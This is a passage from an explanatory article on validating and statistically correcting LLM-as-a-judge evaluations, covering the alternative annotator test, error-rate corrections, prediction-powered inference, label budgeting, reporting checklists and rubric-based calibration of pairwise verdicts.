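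Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Most of these passes were against crowd workers or trained workers, and experts had graded only three of the datasets. With basic instructions, two models passed on the expert-graded dataset that rates emotional support for queer teenagers, but none passed on the other two, MT-Bench and SummEval. Adding four graded examples to the instructions let two models pass on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any of the instructions.

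A single overall result can hide failures. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when asked about colour but struggled when asked about shape, which matters just as much to a dermatologist. On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the highest average share of any model given basic instructions, although its scores correlated only 0.12 with people's. People gave 89% of the summaries top marks for factual consistency, and Mistral gave top marks nearly as often. Testing each criterion separately and giving rare grades more weight reduces this problem.

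With an allowance of 0.2, 50 to 100 outputs were usually enough for a judge to pass, which takes 150 to 300 verdicts because three people have to grade each output. With an allowance of 0.1, judges usually needed 100 to 150 outputs, and on the three expert datasets they did not pass with any number of outputs.

The test also requires the same people to grade all the outputs, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each output, replaces one with the judge's grade and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, grows by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. If the people's alpha is 0.60, the alpha of the panel that includes the judge must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images,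 audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% if each used the best of five kinds of instructions. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test.

A judge passes both tests by agreeing with the group, so it can pass while sharing the group's mistakes or ignoring a minority whose grades are just as defensible. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than the non-experts do. Passing this test can justify using the judge in place of the non-experts, but not in place of the expert.

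### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that passes such a test can still give a misleading pass rate, because it may accept bad outputs more often than it rejects good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a 1978 formula designed for imperfect medical tests. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad outputs it rejects.

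Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and passes 600 of 1,000 outputs. If 500 of the outputs are good, it passes 450 of those and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which makes 600. The formula works backwards from the 600:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate in this example is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The same judge would overstate any true rate below 75% and understate any above it. It also shrinks the gaps between models, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.

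The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from expert labels, and this adds uncertainty. If θ is the true pass rate, p the judge's pass rate on n outputs, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ good outputs and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones, then:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. The table shows the result for the example.

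| Expert labels behind the error rates | Judged outputs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 1,000 | 45–55% |
| 200 good and 200 bad outputs | 1,000 | 42–58% |
| 50 good and 50 bad outputs | 1,000 | 36–64% |
| 50 good and 50 bad outputs | Unlimited | 37–63% |

Running the judge on more outputs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated error rates. An evaluator who ignored the judge and averaged 100 expert labels from a random sample would get an interval of 40–60%, narrower than the corrected estimate gives with the same number of labels. The correction is worthwhile with a better judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, correcting the judge with 100 labels would give 44–56%.

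Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of outputs, the share it would pass if every output were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. If the true rate were 50%, it would take about 640 labels to get an interval that narrow with the same judge.

### Why a new model needs new error rates

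If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, an evaluator could measure them once and correct all later results without further labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key shows which verdicts are right. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

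| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3. The judge built on Gemma 4 may have shared some of its predecessor's mistakes, but Mistral Large had the same difficulty. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared set of error rates, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

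For example, suppose the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity grades a new model whose bad outputs look more polished, so it rejects only 50% of them. If the new model's true pass rate is 45%, the judge passes 0.9 × 45% + 0.5 × 55% = 68% of its outputs. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 63%. The new model then seems 13 points better than the old one, whose true pass rate is 50%, when it is 5 points worse. Newer models' work probably misled the Remote Labor Index's judge in a similar way.

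J is also the denominator of the formula, so the lower it is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and correcting both with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than not correcting. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. The models should not share error rates if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be wrong if it includes zero, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Measuring J for each model also requires many of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

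A judge's error rates can also differ among outputs from the same model. For instance, it may miss more faults in long reports than in short ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation itself and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator with labels for the new model doesn't have to calculate error rates at all. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly and removes it:

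estimate = judge's average on many outputs + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on a few

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 replies. On another 100 replies, chosen at random from the same model's output, the judge passes 62 and a pharmacist passes 51. The pharmacist's pass rate is 11 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 11 points = 49%. The method works equally well with scores from 1 to 5.

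Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance for N outputs with only the judge's score and n outputs with both scores:

variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(expert's score − judge's score) / n

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, but only more expert labels can shrink the second. If the judge is poor, the second term can be so large that the evaluator would do better without the judge. A weight, λ, prevents this:

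estimate = expert's average + λ × (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.57, so the estimate becomes 51 + 0.57 × (60 − 62), or about 50%. The next table compares the methods for that judge, with 100 expert labels, 1,000 judged outputs and a true rate of 50%.

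| Method | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 57–63% |
| Correction from error rates | 36–64% |
| Expert labels only | 40–60% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 41–59% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 42–58% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true rate. Prediction-powered inference does better than the correction from error rates because it also uses the labels as evidence of the model's pass rate. However, it requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled outputs have a different mix of good and bad, while their correction still works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

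With the best λ and plenty of judged outputs, the variance is:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(expert's score) / n

When combined with the judge's scores, each expert label provides as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used alone, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the expert's and the judge's scores.

| Correlation between judge and expert | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
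| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. The judge in the first section's table agreed with the expert on 85% of replies, but the correlation between their verdicts was 0.17. Combining this judge's verdicts with 100 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as 103 expert labels alone.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

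Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best double the value of each label. An evaluator who needs 400 expert labels without a judge therefore needs at least 200 with one. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Experts and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The evaluator chooses the outputs to label at random.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, whatever pattern the judge's errors follow.
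- The judge agrees with experts on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.

The last assumption makes sense if grading a task is about as hard as doing it. A judge that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly will also grade answers to them correctly 80% of the time, so the assumption holds if the model gets at least 80% right.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no other unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ, so the value of a label cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 under these assumptions, which limits the value to 2.

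To illustrate the second part, suppose 90 of a model's 100 outputs are good. A useless judge that passed everything would agree with the experts on 90. If a real judge also agrees on no more than 90, it must reject at least as many good outputs as bad ones, so an output it rejects is at least as likely to be good as bad. At best, such a judge rejects all ten bad outputs and ten good ones. Its ρ² is then 0.44, so 100 labels used with the judge are worth 180 without it. If only 60 of the outputs were good and the judge agreed with the experts on no more than 60, 100 labels would be worth at most 120.

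Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested leading 2024 models as judges of one another's answers on MMLU, and GPT-4 as a judge of responses on MT-Bench. Using a judge made each label worth more than two only when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Shared errors reduce the savings further. If a judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly only when the stronger model it is judging does too, 100 labels are worth at most about 112. Without correction, such a judge would also rank stronger models in reverse order, because it marks a model wrong whenever the model answers correctly and the judge's own answer is incorrect.

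A judge that makes fewer errors than the model it grades can save more expert labels. If it makes half as many errors, each expert label can be worth up to four labels used without a judge. This may happen when grading is easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to notice that an advertisement is missing a scene. Dividing outputs into groups and applying the method within each group is less promising. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, a label was worth at most two in every one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

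### Graded quality

Many open-ended tasks are graded rather than marked pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues extended part of their result to judges that give a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. The limit of 2 still applies to prediction-powered inference if the judge, after adjusting its probabilities to match how often answers are correct, is no more accurate than the model it is judging. In practice, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, probabilities made every label more valuable than pass-or-fail verdicts did, but each label was still worth less than 2 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

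That result still requires experts to give pass-or-fail verdicts. If they grade essays from 1 to 6, the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still gives the value of a label in prediction-powered inference, but the limit of 2 no longer follows, because the proof compares the judge's accuracy with the model's pass rate, and such grades have no pass rate. An evaluator can instead measure the correlation on the labelled sample. On LiveMedBench, for example, GPT-4.1's scores for whole replies correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54. If that is a Pearson correlation and also holds among a single model's replies, 100 physician labels would be worth about 141 labels used without the judge.

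### How to spend scarce labels

Suppose an evaluator has a budget for 300 expert verdicts on a model's outputs. Three experts could grade the same 60 outputs to test the judge, and the other 120 verdicts could go to 120 further outputs. Choosing one expert's verdict at random for each of the 60 and adding the other 120 gives 180 labelled outputs for the correction. With the judge from the earlier example and plenty of judged outputs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Labelling 300 different outputs and using no judge would be equally precise. The test is therefore hard to justify for a single evaluation, but it may be worthwhile if the evaluator keeps using the judge for similar work.

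Evaluators can reduce the number of expert labels they need by choosing carefully which outputs to label. To compare two models, experts should grade both models' outputs on the same requests, so that differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel out. When using a judge's error rates to correct its results, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For their judge and a model with a true pass rate of 10%, that would mean labelling about 14 bad outputs for every good one. But the evaluator can't know in advance which outputs are bad, and choosing only those that the judge rejected would distort the error rates.

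Evaluators should not test a judge on the same labels they used to improve its instructions, because the instructions may fit those outputs unusually well. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends a pilot with both random outputs and deliberately difficult ones. The difficult outputs help reveal weaknesses, but including them in the average would make the model or the judge look worse than it is.

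### What to report

*LLJ Cards* is a set of 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, grouped under context, criteria, piloting, the judge's set-up and its evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the judge's exact version, date of access, settings and full instructions, because companies can change or withdraw a model without notice. They also ask which other models and instructions the evaluator tried, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a good result came from the first attempt or the best of twenty. They advise testing a judge again in each new context instead of relying on an earlier study.

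The questions are broad, and few of them ask for particular statistics. The studies in this section suggest some to add:

- who the experts were and how closely they agreed with one another
- the allowance in the alternative annotator test, with the reason for it, and how many of the experts the judge beat
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals
- the pass rate before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the expert labels

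### Putting pairwise verdicts on a common scale

These corrections apply to scores and pass rates. The problem with pairwise verdicts is that the winner for one request may be worse than the loser for another. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for search engines, where a judge ranks the documents found for each search.

The judge first compares documents within each search, ten at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into tournament scores. The judge then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document. The easiest is whether the document is on the right topic, and harder ones include whether it answers the search directly and whether it covers the subject in depth.

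Item response theory, a method for scoring people who take a test, connects the two sets of results. It gives each question a difficulty, β, and a value, γ, for how sharply the question separates good documents from bad ones. If a document's quality is a, then:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − β)))

a = τ × tournament score + α

β and γ are the same for all searches, while each search has its own τ and α. A program chooses the values that best fit the judge's answers. The order of documents within a search never changes, because τ is always positive.

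Suppose two searches both have a τ of 1, and the best document for each has a tournament score of 1. The first search's documents get mostly yes answers, so α is 1 and its best document has a quality of 2. The second search's documents get mostly no answers, so α is −2 and its best document has a quality of −1. For the question about answering the search directly, Schmidt and colleagues estimated β at 0.71 and γ at 1.16. The first document therefore has an 82% chance of a yes and the second a 12% chance, although each came first in its own tournament.

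To test the method, 46 paid graders with relevant degrees gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing the judge's scores. The Spearman correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with the tournament scores to 0.795 after calibration. The graders answered questions that closely resembled the judge's, such as whether a document was useful and whether it answered the search. This similarity probably raised the correlations.

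Schmidt and colleagues tested the method only on search results. Medical advice or essays would need different questions, ideally written by experts, because judges' own rubrics performed poorly in earlier studies. The calibration uses only the judge's answers, so if the judge answers yes too often, the scores will be too high. An evaluator would still need expert labels on a random sample to detect and correct this bias.
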